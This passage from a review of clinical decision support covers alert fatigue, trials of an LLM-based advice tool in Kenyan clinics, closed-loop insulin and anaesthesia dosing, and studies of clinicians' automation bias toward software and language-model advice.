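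| Broad alert, tired clinicians correct a quarter | 575 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 288 |
| Narrow alert, clinicians correct half | 159 | 60 | 30 | 3 | 53 |
| Narrow alert, clinicians correct four fifths | 159 | 60 | 48 | About 5 | 33 |

The narrow alert misses 20 errors that the broad one would have caught. It can still prevent more harm, but only if clinicians trust it more because it is right more often. A hospital that narrows its alerts is relying on that change in behaviour, and should measure whether it happens. Kwan and colleagues offer only weak support for expecting it. Trials that considered alert fatigue did 1.7 points better than the other trials, with an interval from 3.5 points worse to 6.8 points better.

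Doctors are open to some interruptions. Medlock and colleagues asked Dutch general practitioners about 20 possible rules for prescribing to older patients, and 28 of the 43 they invited replied. For 17 of the rules, more than half of the respondents wanted support. They also chose pop-ups and other interruptive forms more often than quiet ones (54% of answers against 35%). They mostly wanted help when they felt responsible for a task and thought they might forget it. Their most common reason for declining help was that they would easily recognise the need themselves. The doctors had not yet used the system, however, and they may like pop-ups less after seeing them many times.

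### Does it help if the doctor only has to confirm?

Advice may change practice more if it names a treatment, and more still if the clinician only has to confirm the order. The evidence for these two claims is different, and weaker than one might expect.

Kappen, Noordegraaf and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation*, say that the literature favours adding a treatment recommendation to a prediction of risk. Kappen had worked on a series of studies that did this for nausea and vomiting after surgery. The recommendations improved both doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes, although doctors did not follow them for 34% of patients. The essay leaves open whether those doctors had good reasons or couldn't tell if the advice suited the patient.

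Most of the wider support comes from meta-regression, which compares trials whose software had a certain feature with trials whose software lacked it. The trials may differ in many other ways, so something other than the feature may explain a difference in their results. One such review, by Lobach and colleagues, found that recommendations worked better than assessments of the patient alone, but another, by Arditi and colleagues, did not find this.

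Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, took a more direct approach by collecting 66 trials that compared two versions of decision support. In the one trial included in their main analysis on this point, adding a recommendation changed adherence to good practice by −0.4 percentage points. In another, it made a difference of one point. Two trials can't settle the matter, but these don't support the idea that naming the treatment is enough to improve adherence.

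The evidence for prepared orders that clinicians confirm comes mainly from Kwan and colleagues. Systems that let clinicians carry out the recommended action within the tool gained 4.4 points more than systems that did not (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.9). This is again a comparison between different trials, and their final model kept only paediatric settings and low initial adherence, not this feature. None of the comparisons in Van de Velde and colleagues' main results isolates the effect of a ready-made order. It is reasonable to expect that saving a doctor several steps helps, but the 4.4-point estimate is too uncertain to plan around.

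The evidence conflicts more clearly on whether it helps to make refusal harder. In Kwan and colleagues' analysis, systems that required a reason for an override gained 4.8 points more than the others (0.1 to 9.6). According to Van de Velde and colleagues, *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems (2013)*, a meta-regression of 162 trials, also linked this requirement to success. In their own head-to-head evidence, requiring a response made almost no difference, changing adherence by 0.1 points in one trial and by a median of −2.0 in three others.

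In interviews by Jones and colleagues, 17 of the 22 clinicians wanted the tool to open by itself with suitable orders already selected, for example with doses adjusted to the patient's kidney function. Eight of the 11 physicians also wanted room for their own judgement. Several complained that existing tools generate overlapping orders that someone then has to clean up. The interviews did not measure the effect of pre-selected orders. Pre-selection probably increases the number of orders that doctors sign, but a doctor who signs without reading will sign a wrong dose as readily as a right one. A trial would therefore have to count inappropriate orders as well as recommended ones.

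Offering advice automatically, instead of waiting for the clinician to ask, had the largest effect in the head-to-head trials. It raised adherence by a median of 22.2 points in three trials. Van de Velde and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low, but the older studies reviewed by Pearson and colleagues also favour automatic advice. When advice was given before the clinician chose a drug, it succeeded in 12 of 20 studies if it was automatic and in none of three if the clinician had to request it. Automatic advice also causes alert fatigue, so a hospital can't switch it on for everything.

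### Language-model advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health has tried both approaches with a language model. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians pressed a button and chose one of four questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 then commented on the record, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months in 2024. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that runs in the background at every visit but still leaves every decision to the clinician. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore, and a red pop-up marks advice that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing.

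Korom and colleagues, who include staff of both Penda and OpenAI, studied this second version in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The tool used GPT-4o, which Penda preferred to slower reasoning models because late advice is useless. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult. Independent physicians rated records from both groups and found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with the tool. It prevented one visit with a treatment error for every 13.9 visits in which clinicians had it, which implies that the raters found such errors in over half of the visits without it. The share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so the clinicians may have learned from the alerts as well as obeyed them.

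But the raters judged what clinicians had written down, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can lower the number of apparent errors without changing the medicine patients take. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether an almost identical tool helped patients. Between April and July 2025, the researchers assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Patients were unevenly spread across the clinics,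 and after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool. The interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The evidence on prescribing was also mixed. Reviewers of records from 2,000 visits more often found an appropriate treatment plan with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 1.71), but the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use or incorrect malaria treatment. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost four cents per patient. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

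The trial's review of 1,000 red alerts complicates the usual account of alert fatigue. Experts rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians nevertheless followed it fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these responses unjustified. Low precision can't be the main reason here, unless clinicians saw much of the advice as correct but not worth acting on. They may also have lacked the time, or have already settled the plan with the patient. (Following the 42 bad pieces of advice would have been a different kind of failure.)

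The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If red alerts appeared in 35% of visits, as they did by the end of the earlier study, clinicians would deal with them in about 70 visits for each failure prevented. The interval around the estimate runs from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the true figure could be as low as 27 visits, or there might be no benefit. GPT-4o is no longer a strong model, and a better one might do more, but not for patients whose clinicians ignored its advice. Effects on hospital admissions and deaths are even harder to establish. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect.

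## Systems that adjust doses on their own

A closed-loop system measures the patient, computes a dose and delivers it without anyone approving each dose, so unlike AI Consult in Penda's clinics, it does not depend on anyone following its advice. The best-established example is insulin for diabetes, and anaesthetists have tested similar systems for the drugs that keep patients unconscious during surgery. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), also covers ventilators that adjust oxygen and pumps that adjust blood pressure drugs.

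### From sensor reading to insulin dose

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it for life. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages blood vessels and nerves over the years, while too much can cause confusion, unconsciousness or death.

Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, is one of the loops that now do part of this dosing. Breton and Kovatchev (2021) describe its rules in detail in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*. Both work at the University of Virginia, which developed the algorithm. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and the software combines its readings with a record of the insulin already delivered to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. It needs a prediction because insulin given under the skin takes time to reach the blood. If the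 pump stopped only once glucose was too low, the insulin already under the skin would push it lower still.

The software then adjusts the background insulin, which the pump delivers around the clock, and sometimes adds a separate correction dose:

| Predicted glucose in 30 minutes (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the programmed rate |
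| 160 to 180 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

It repeats this every five minutes, or 288 times a day, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. The same review explains that the correction depends on a setting called the insulin sensitivity factor, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers a particular person's glucose. With the target of 110 mg/dL that Breton and Kovatchev give, the rule is:

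correction dose = 0.6 × (predicted glucose − 110) ÷ sensitivity factor

Suppose a woman's sensitivity factor is 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin. She has underestimated the rice in her dinner, and the software predicts a glucose of 210 mg/dL. A full correction to 110 mg/dL would be (210 − 110) ÷ 50, or 2 units. The pump gives 60% of that, 1.2 units, which should bring her down to about 150 mg/dL.

Holding back 40% of the dose protects her if the sensor reads too high. If the reading is 60 mg/dL too high, her glucose is really heading for 150, and the full 2 units would lower it to a dangerous 50, while 1.2 units would lower it to 90. If the sensor is right and she needs more insulin, the pump can give another correction an hour later.

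A wrong setting uses up that margin. If someone had entered her sensitivity factor as 25, the pump would give 2.4 units. That dose would lower her glucose from 210 to 90, which is safe, but with the same sensor error, her glucose would actually start at 150 and fall to 30.

*Coming of age*, a review of the artificial pancreas, describes one family of loops that calculates the dose from how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing. Another family, like Control-IQ, uses a model of how insulin affects glucose. Many loops also have a separate safety module that can stop a bad dose when the main calculation is wrong. It caps the delivery rate or the amount of insulin still active in the body, or suspends delivery when glucose is low or falling.

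A blocked tube or a lost wireless connection can stop the pump from delivering the dose. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), the American rule for this kind of software, requires the controller to keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the sensor or pump. The controller must also record its commands, alarms and malfunctions so that someone can work out what went wrong. In Control-IQ, if the sensor signal is missing for 20 minutes, the software stops adjusting doses and the pump returns to the background rate in the person's settings. That rate does not change with current glucose, so the person has to manage the pump as they would an ordinary one until the signal returns.

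### Time in range and low glucose

Trials of insulin loops mostly report "time in range", the share of the day that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Breton and Kovatchev summarise two randomised trials of Control-IQ, one with 168 people aged 14 and over and the other with 101 children aged six to 13. Both compared it with a pump and a glucose sensor not joined in a loop. Time in range was 11 percentage points higher with Control-IQ in each trial, or more than two and a half hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL was 0.9 percentage points lower in the older group and 0.4 points lower in the children, and nobody using the loop had severe hypoglycaemia.

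Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) found bigger gains in a much larger analysis, *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes*, which combined 46 randomised trials with 4,113 participants. Compared with insulin pump therapy alone, the more advanced loops that still rely on the user at meals raised time in range by 24.1 points (95% confidence interval 18.2 to 29.9). Some of that gain probably comes from the sensor, since people who can see their glucose can act on it themselves, so the 11 points from the Control-IQ trials are a better guide to what the automatic dosing adds. Stahl-Pehe and colleagues also found signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

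The evidence on low glucose is weaker. In the same analysis, the advanced loops cut time below 70 mg/dL by 3.4 percentage points compared with a pump alone, but this evidence was of low certainty, and there was no convincing difference in time below 54, where lows become more dangerous. Results look better when loops are compared with injections. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a randomised trial in which the loop cut time below 70 by 4.8 percentage points, more than an hour a day, in a group that already had fairly good average glucose. Severe lows in the trial occurred at a rate of 1.82 per 100 years of loop use. Events that rare are hard to compare in a trial of a few hundred people, which is one reason researchers measure time spent with low glucose instead.

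The benefits seem to last outside trials. Breton and Kovatchev followed 9,451 people who used Control-IQ for a year, and the loop controlled their insulin for a median of 94% of the time. Median time in range rose from 63.6% to 73.6%, while time below 70 mg/dL stayed at about 1%. But the study had no control group, and almost all the participants had already used a pump that suspended insulin before a predicted low. It also included only people who kept using the system for a full year, so it provides little evidence about those who stopped.

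Closed-loop systems also help people with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. In *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 adults and found that time in the target glucose range increased by 22 percentage points.

### Meals and other work left to the patient

Most commercial insulin loops are "hybrid", meaning the user still has to tell them about meals. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of the technology, explains that a dose before eating makes up for the slow absorption of insulin. Carbohydrates can raise glucose faster than a later correction can lower it. But *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* points out that people often misjudge the carbohydrates or forget to enter them, which makes the dose wrong.

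The user also has to treat lows. A pump that gives only insulin can stop delivering it but can't raise glucose or take back a dose. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement, warns that Control-IQ does not detect when someone has eaten sugar to treat a low. When the sugar raises glucose, the software may deliver more insulin. Someone, usually the patient together with a clinician, also has to choose the settings used to calculate doses.

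Fully closed loops don't require users to announce meals. The one in *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* also calculates insulin sensitivity automatically, and the user has only two optional buttons, which temporarily strengthen or weaken its dosing. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a fully closed loop in 26 adults on dialysis, whose glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the loop and 37.7% with their usual insulin. One person had a severe low during the loop period, while the algorithm was not running. Someone who has stopped thinking about insulin doses may be poorly prepared for times when the algorithm is off.

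Evidence for fully closed loops in type 1 diabetes is limited. Stahl-Pehe and colleagues found only one eligible trial. The loop's 25.5-point advantage over a pump alone received a "high" certainty rating, but they do not consider the result well established. Their caution is justified because the result comes from a single small comparison in people who started with very poor control. When MiniMed (2026), a pump manufacturer, announced American clearance for a new pump in November, it still described its fully closed loop as investigational.

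### Closed-loop anaesthesia

During surgery, many anaesthetists keep the patient unconscious with a continuous infusion of propofol. The patient may wake if the dose is too low, while too much delays recovery and can lower blood pressure. A sensor on the forehead picks up the brain's electrical activity, and a monitor converts it into the bispectral index (BIS), a score from 0 to 100. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60.

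*Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* reports a multicentre randomised trial of a system that reads the BIS every five seconds and averages it every three minutes, so that it doesn't react to every brief disturbance in the signal. Each band of averages corresponds to a target concentration of propofol, and the pump adjusts the infusion to reach it. If the BIS stays outside 45 to 55, the software revises the target concentrations themselves. The paper's discussion makes a weaker claim than its title, that the loop controlled BIS "slightly better" than anaesthetists did.

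Other trials favour closed-loop control. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection*, a trial of 242 patients found that a closed loop kept BIS within 10 points of the target for considerably longer than manual control did. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* reports that, in a trial of 120 children aged one to six, those on the closed loop spent more time with a BIS between 40 and 60 (P = 0.014) and less time too lightly anaesthetised (P = 0.010). The loop also adjusted the propofol more often than the anaesthetists did.

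Automating a different drug did not have the same effect. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* tested software that adjusted an opioid during burn surgery, using a monitor of the patient's response to pain. BIS was on target 37% of the time with the software and 43% with standard practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study shows how often depth of anaesthesia can miss its target even with a BIS monitor in the room, though it did not test a propofol loop.

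Keeping BIS steady also does not ensure that an operation goes well. Propofol lowers blood pressure, and a loop that measures only BIS will not detect bleeding. In its guidance on closed loops, the FDA therefore asks manufacturers to identify cases where clinicians would assess the whole patient but the device follows a single measurement. Some evidence suggests that loops have benefits beyond a steady BIS. *Robotic Anesthesia* describes a heart surgery trial in which patients on a loop needed less propofol at the start and had less hypotension, but the trial had only 22 patients in each group.

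More ambitious systems adjust several drugs together. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* describes one that controls propofol, an opioid and a muscle relaxant. The anaesthetist still decides whether the patient is fit for surgery, secures the airway, sets the targets and deals with bleeding or an allergic reaction. The patient also has a specialist nearby who can take over at once, unlike a person asleep at home with an insulin pump.

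### Four conditions, and three drugs that test them

Insulin and propofol suit a closed loop because their effects can be measured every few minutes or even seconds. The effects also appear soon after the dose and are roughly predictable. Each adjustment is small, so the next one can correct most mistakes. Designers can also set hard limits, such as a maximum dose or a glucose level at which delivery stops, that hold even if the main calculation fails.

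These conditions depend on one another. Frequent measurement is of little use if the drug acts slowly, because the software will detect no improvement and add more before the first dose has worked. A small dose change can be corrected only if someone or something measures its result in time. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to study delays in the patient's response, and how the response varies between patients and within one patient over time, for example as a disease progresses.

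Antidepressants meet few of these conditions. Suppose software adjusts sertraline using a weekly mood questionnaire and adds 50 mg whenever the score has not improved. Sertraline often takes several weeks to work, so a patient who starts at 50 mg could reach 200 mg, the usual maximum, by the fourth week without anyone knowing whether 50 mg would have been enough. The score may also change because the patient has lost a job or started sleeping better. A dose cap, though easy to program, would not protect a young patient who develops suicidal thoughts in the first weeks of treatment. Software could send the questionnaire and alert a clinician to a worrying answer without adjusting the dose.

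Chemotherapy is less suited to automatic dose adjustment. Patients often receive it in cycles of about three weeks, and doctors may not scan the tumour until after several cycles. Each dose is large and irreversible. If a dose is too low, the patient may lose a chance of cure that a higher dose later will not restore. Blood counts do change within a week or two, so software could safely block the next cycle when white cells are below an agreed limit, without choosing the dose itself.

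Warfarin, a blood thinner, is an intermediate case. Its effect can be measured well with the international normalised ratio (INR), which shows how slowly the blood clots. For many patients the target is between 2 and 3, since a lower value risks a clot and a higher one a bleed. Doctors can change the dose in small steps and reverse an excessive effect with vitamin K. But warfarin takes days to act fully, and diet and other drugs alter the response. Measurements are also far apart. An insulin loop adjusts the dose every five minutes, whereas the trial protocol in *Evaluation of a pharmacogenetic-based warfarin dosing algorithm* has patients tested weekly at first and every 30 days once they are stable.

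### Dose calculators and the person who confirms

Software can calculate warfarin doses well. *Effects of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant therapy* found that dosing algorithms matched physicians. In its example, a patient takes two tablets (5 mg) a day for four days and reaches an INR of 2.6. The scheme then halves the dose to one tablet a day. On day 8 the INR is 2.0, at the bottom of the usual range, so the scheme raises the dose from seven tablets a week to eight and sets another test for day 15. This feedback loop is much like the insulin one, except that each correction needs a blood test and a week's wait.

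Better starting doses may help too. *Implementation of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin with point-of-care genetic testing* compared clinics that used a genetic test to calculate the first doses with matched clinics that followed usual practice. Patients spent 62.7% of the time in the target INR range at the clinics that used the test and 55.3% at the others. The clinics were not randomised, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. A formula may also fit some populations better than others. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Application of a warfarin dosing calculator to guide individualized dosing*, tested a calculator in China because its developers had based it on European and American patients.

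Dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, takes more complicated arithmetic. The software starts with a model of how patients typically clear the drug, adjusts it for the patient's weight, kidney function and measured blood levels, and calculates the dose most likely to reach the target level. *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (Alghamdi, 2026) found 15 studies of such software in ordinary care, 11 of them on vancomycin. In *Prospective validation of a model-informed precision dosing tool for vancomycin treatment* (Kalamees, Soeorg and colleagues, 2024), newborns had their doses adjusted every 36 to 48 hours. The target level of 10 to 15 mg/L was reached in 62% of cases, compared with 37% in an earlier group treated without the software.

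The models' predictions still have large errors. *Subgroup-based model selection to improve the prediction of vancomycin concentrations* tested published models on adults in intensive care. In patients not used to choose the model, the best single model was off by an average of 30%, and a tool that picked a model for each type of patient was off by 28%. If the predicted level is 12.5 mg/L, a 28% error means the true level is about 9 or 16 mg/L, both outside the newborns' target range. A new blood test can reveal the error, but the patient may have had several doses by then.

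A pharmacist or doctor has time to check a vancomycin dose that changes every day or two. The most useful thing to check is probably the data, such as whether the nurse took the blood sample at the recorded time. Approving every adjustment an insulin loop makes, at 15 seconds each, would take 72 minutes a day, much of it at night. A person's check is therefore easier to fit into treatments that change slowly, and it is also more necessary there because errors last longer.

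But waiting for a person can mean that nobody changes the dose. Many people with type 2 diabetes take one daily dose of long-acting insulin, which they or their clinician should raise until glucose before breakfast reaches a target. *Insights into the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Mobile Insulin Titration Application* reports that these increases can be delayed by three to six months. *The Effectiveness of an App (Insulia) in Recommending Basal Insulin Doses* describes an app that suggests a dose whenever the patient asks, within objectives set by the doctor. In a randomised trial of its predecessor with 191 patients, HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the previous two to three months, fell by 1.48 percentage points with the app, 1.44 with an automated telephone system and 0.92 with standard care. The similar results for the app and the telephone system suggest that the benefit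 probably came from adjusting the dose regularly rather than from the app itself.

With an app like this, the doctor approves the goals in advance and the patient decides each day whether to inject the suggested dose. The patient can easily spot a mistyped glucose reading, but may not know that a late snack can distort the calculation. *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem* notes that irregular late-night eating causes problems for these simple rules, because mealtime insulin may still be working at bedtime. If that insulin lowers the morning reading, the app may leave the long-acting dose too low. If the snack raises the reading, the app may recommend more insulin than the patient needs on a night without a snack.

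## How clinicians come to rely too much on software, and what reduces it

A doctor who checks the software's dose protects the patient only by noticing when the dose is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself, makes that less likely. It can cause commission errors, in which the clinician does something wrong because the software advised it, and omission errors, in which the clinician misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

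A doctor who cut the potassium dose of the child with cystinosis because of the alert would have made a commission error. If the dose had instead been far too low and no alert had appeared, a doctor who took that as reassurance would have made an omission error. Omission errors are harder for a hospital to find afterwards, because its log of accepted and overridden alerts has no entry when no alert appears.

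### Why people stop checking

Most of the early research comes from aviation and industrial process control. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained over-reliance as a problem of how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to watch gives less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling. In 2012 Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of how often automation bias occurs, what affects it and what reduces it, focusing on clinical decision support.

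Many researchers believed that people relied too much on software only when they had several tasks at once. A systematic review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), found that this also happened in some single tasks. Lyell and Coiera suggested that the difficulty of verifying the software's advice might explain why it happens in some tasks and not others.

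Doctors can easily check some prescribing advice. If the software warns of a penicillin allergy, the doctor can look at one line of the record or ask the patient. A vancomycin dose from dosing software is much harder to check, because few doctors could repeat the calculation by hand. Better screen design will not solve this problem, because software is often most useful for the calculations that people find hardest.

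People also generalise from the cases in which the software was right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A system that is wrong one time in ten would give ten correct answers in a row about a third of the time, so such a run is weak evidence of reliability.

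More accurate software can make the remaining errors harder to catch. A doctor who reviews 40 orders a day from software with a 5% error rate will see about two wrong orders a day. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the doctor will see a wrong order about once every 25 working days, and careful checking will seem pointless on the days in between.

The evidence on workload is less consistent. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists three conditions under which people are least likely to catch a system's errors: the system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, time pressure did not change how often they gave up a correct estimate for the software's wrong one, but it did seem to make the resulting errors larger. The experts made this mistake in 38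 of 560 assessments (about 7%), but the 560 include all the assessments in which the software was right, so the figure does not show how often they followed wrong advice.

### The electronic prescribing experiment

Lyell and colleagues ran the most direct test of automation bias in prescribing. They recruited 120 medical students in Australia who were in the last two years of their degrees. Most had training in safe prescribing but little experience of prescribing software. Each student worked through nine imaginary cases on a simulated system. Each case gave a short patient history and a list of drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient while the rest were safe. A clinical pharmacist rated prescribing the dangerous drug as a potentially lethal error in one case, a serious error in five and a significant error in three.

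In three of the cases the software gave no alerts, and the researchers told the students this and advised them to use a drug reference to check for errors. In another three it correctly alerted them to the dangerous drug. In the remaining three it gave no alert about the dangerous drug and a false alert about a safe one. The researchers randomly assigned which cases each student saw with each kind of software. Students had to prescribe three drugs in the simpler cases and eight in the complex ones, and the researchers interrupted some of the simpler cases with a dose calculation.

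After an alert, the students could remove a drug or override the alert with a reason. They could open the drug reference from the alert, the chart or the order screen, and the reference contained what they needed to identify the errors. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check each alert against the reference.

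| Software | Cases in which students missed the dangerous drug | Cases in which students left out the safe drug being tested |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal. But when the software missed the dangerous drug, the students also missed it (an omission error) in 77.8% of cases, 28.7 percentage points more than when they had no alerts. False alerts had an even larger effect, and students who received them withheld a drug the patient needed in nearly two thirds of cases.

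Neither interruptions nor complexity changed the results much. Without alerts, the students found about as many errors in complex cases as in simple ones, so the complex cases were probably not hard enough to test the effect of complexity. After an interruption, the students could see the half-finished order on the screen, which made it easy to resume, but a doctor called to another patient may not have that help.

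The figures can't be applied directly to a hospital. The students were 24 years old on average, and no patient could come to harm. The alerts were wrong in half of the cases that had them, which may have made the students more suspicious than a doctor with reliable software would be. If so, the experiment understates the problem. Because every case with a missed error also had a false alert, the experiment can't separate their effects. Some students may have overlooked the dangerous drug because they had dealt with the false alert and thought the software had found the problem.

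Even so, the results don't favour switching the alerts off. The figures for missed errors imply that these students would miss fewer errors with alerts than without them unless the software failed to flag more than about 59% of the dangerous drugs. At that rate, they would miss about 49% of errors either way (0.59 × 77.8% + 0.41 × 8.3%). The threshold would probably be much lower for experienced prescribers, who find more errors on their own, and the calculation doesn't include the safe drugs that false alerts stop.

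Studies suggest that practising doctors also rely too much on software. Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment by Goddard and colleagues in which general practitioners changed correct drug choices to incorrect ones after receiving wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots.

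### When AI gives doctors wrong advice

An alert usually gives a short, fixed warning, but a language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer, with reasons that seem to fit the patient. Trials in which researchers deliberately insert errors are the best way to measure how this affects clinicians' decisions, because the researchers know which advice is wrong and can control who sees it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations had no errors for half of the doctors and had deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. According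 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the model.

Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three altered cases accounted for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors who saw flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

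In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first unaided and then after seeing a language model's answer with the guideline or textbook passages it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the doctor abandoned the right answer.

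Doctors abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported the model's wrong answer, compared with two of 25 when no citation seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may also have been more convincing in other ways. A passage about the right disease and the right drug can seem to support a dose that it never mentions.

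Doctors may also fail to learn from results that contradict the software. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors decided, one patient at a time, whether to give an experimental drug to 60 imaginary patients. An AI label marked half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The label was meaningless, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Although the doctors found out immediately whether each patient had recovered, they gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others, and at the end they judged it more effective in the first group.

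The doctors' own choices helped to hide the mistake. At those rates of treatment, about 65% of the patients with the favourable label would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them got the drug. The label therefore seems correct unless the doctor compares only treated patients. In a second experiment the drug had no effect in either group, and the doctors did not realise this. These results are a reason to doubt that a hospital's clinicians will notice a faulty prediction from experience, especially since real outcomes arrive weeks later and are far noisier.

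Doctors do catch some dangerous advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin. The doctors set doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for six patients with sepsis. They then saw what they thought was an AI's recommendation and said whether they would stop it from taking effect automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those for which they asked for a senior opinion.

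But the unsafe doses were extreme, which makes them easier to recognise than a dose that is 40% too high, and the doctors had no time pressure. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, recorded 37% more fixations on unsafe recommendations than on safe ones, but the doctors did not look more at the chart or the patient monitor, where they could have found out why a recommendation was wrong. They seem to have recognised a strange dose mostly by comparing it with what they already had in mind.

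Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records from the first version of the Kenyan AI Consult tool. In 67 of these cases (58%), the recommendation appeared in the clinician's final notes. The tool also helped clinicians completely remove a risk from their original notes in 118 cases, so it probably did more good than harm if the risks were equally serious. Clinicians can also rely on the tool too little. In the later trial by Agweyu and colleagues, they did not fully follow most of its sound advice.

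Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors copied from a language model. It compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison covered all the notes together, so it could easily miss a few harmful suggestions that doctors had accepted.

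### When review makes the result worse

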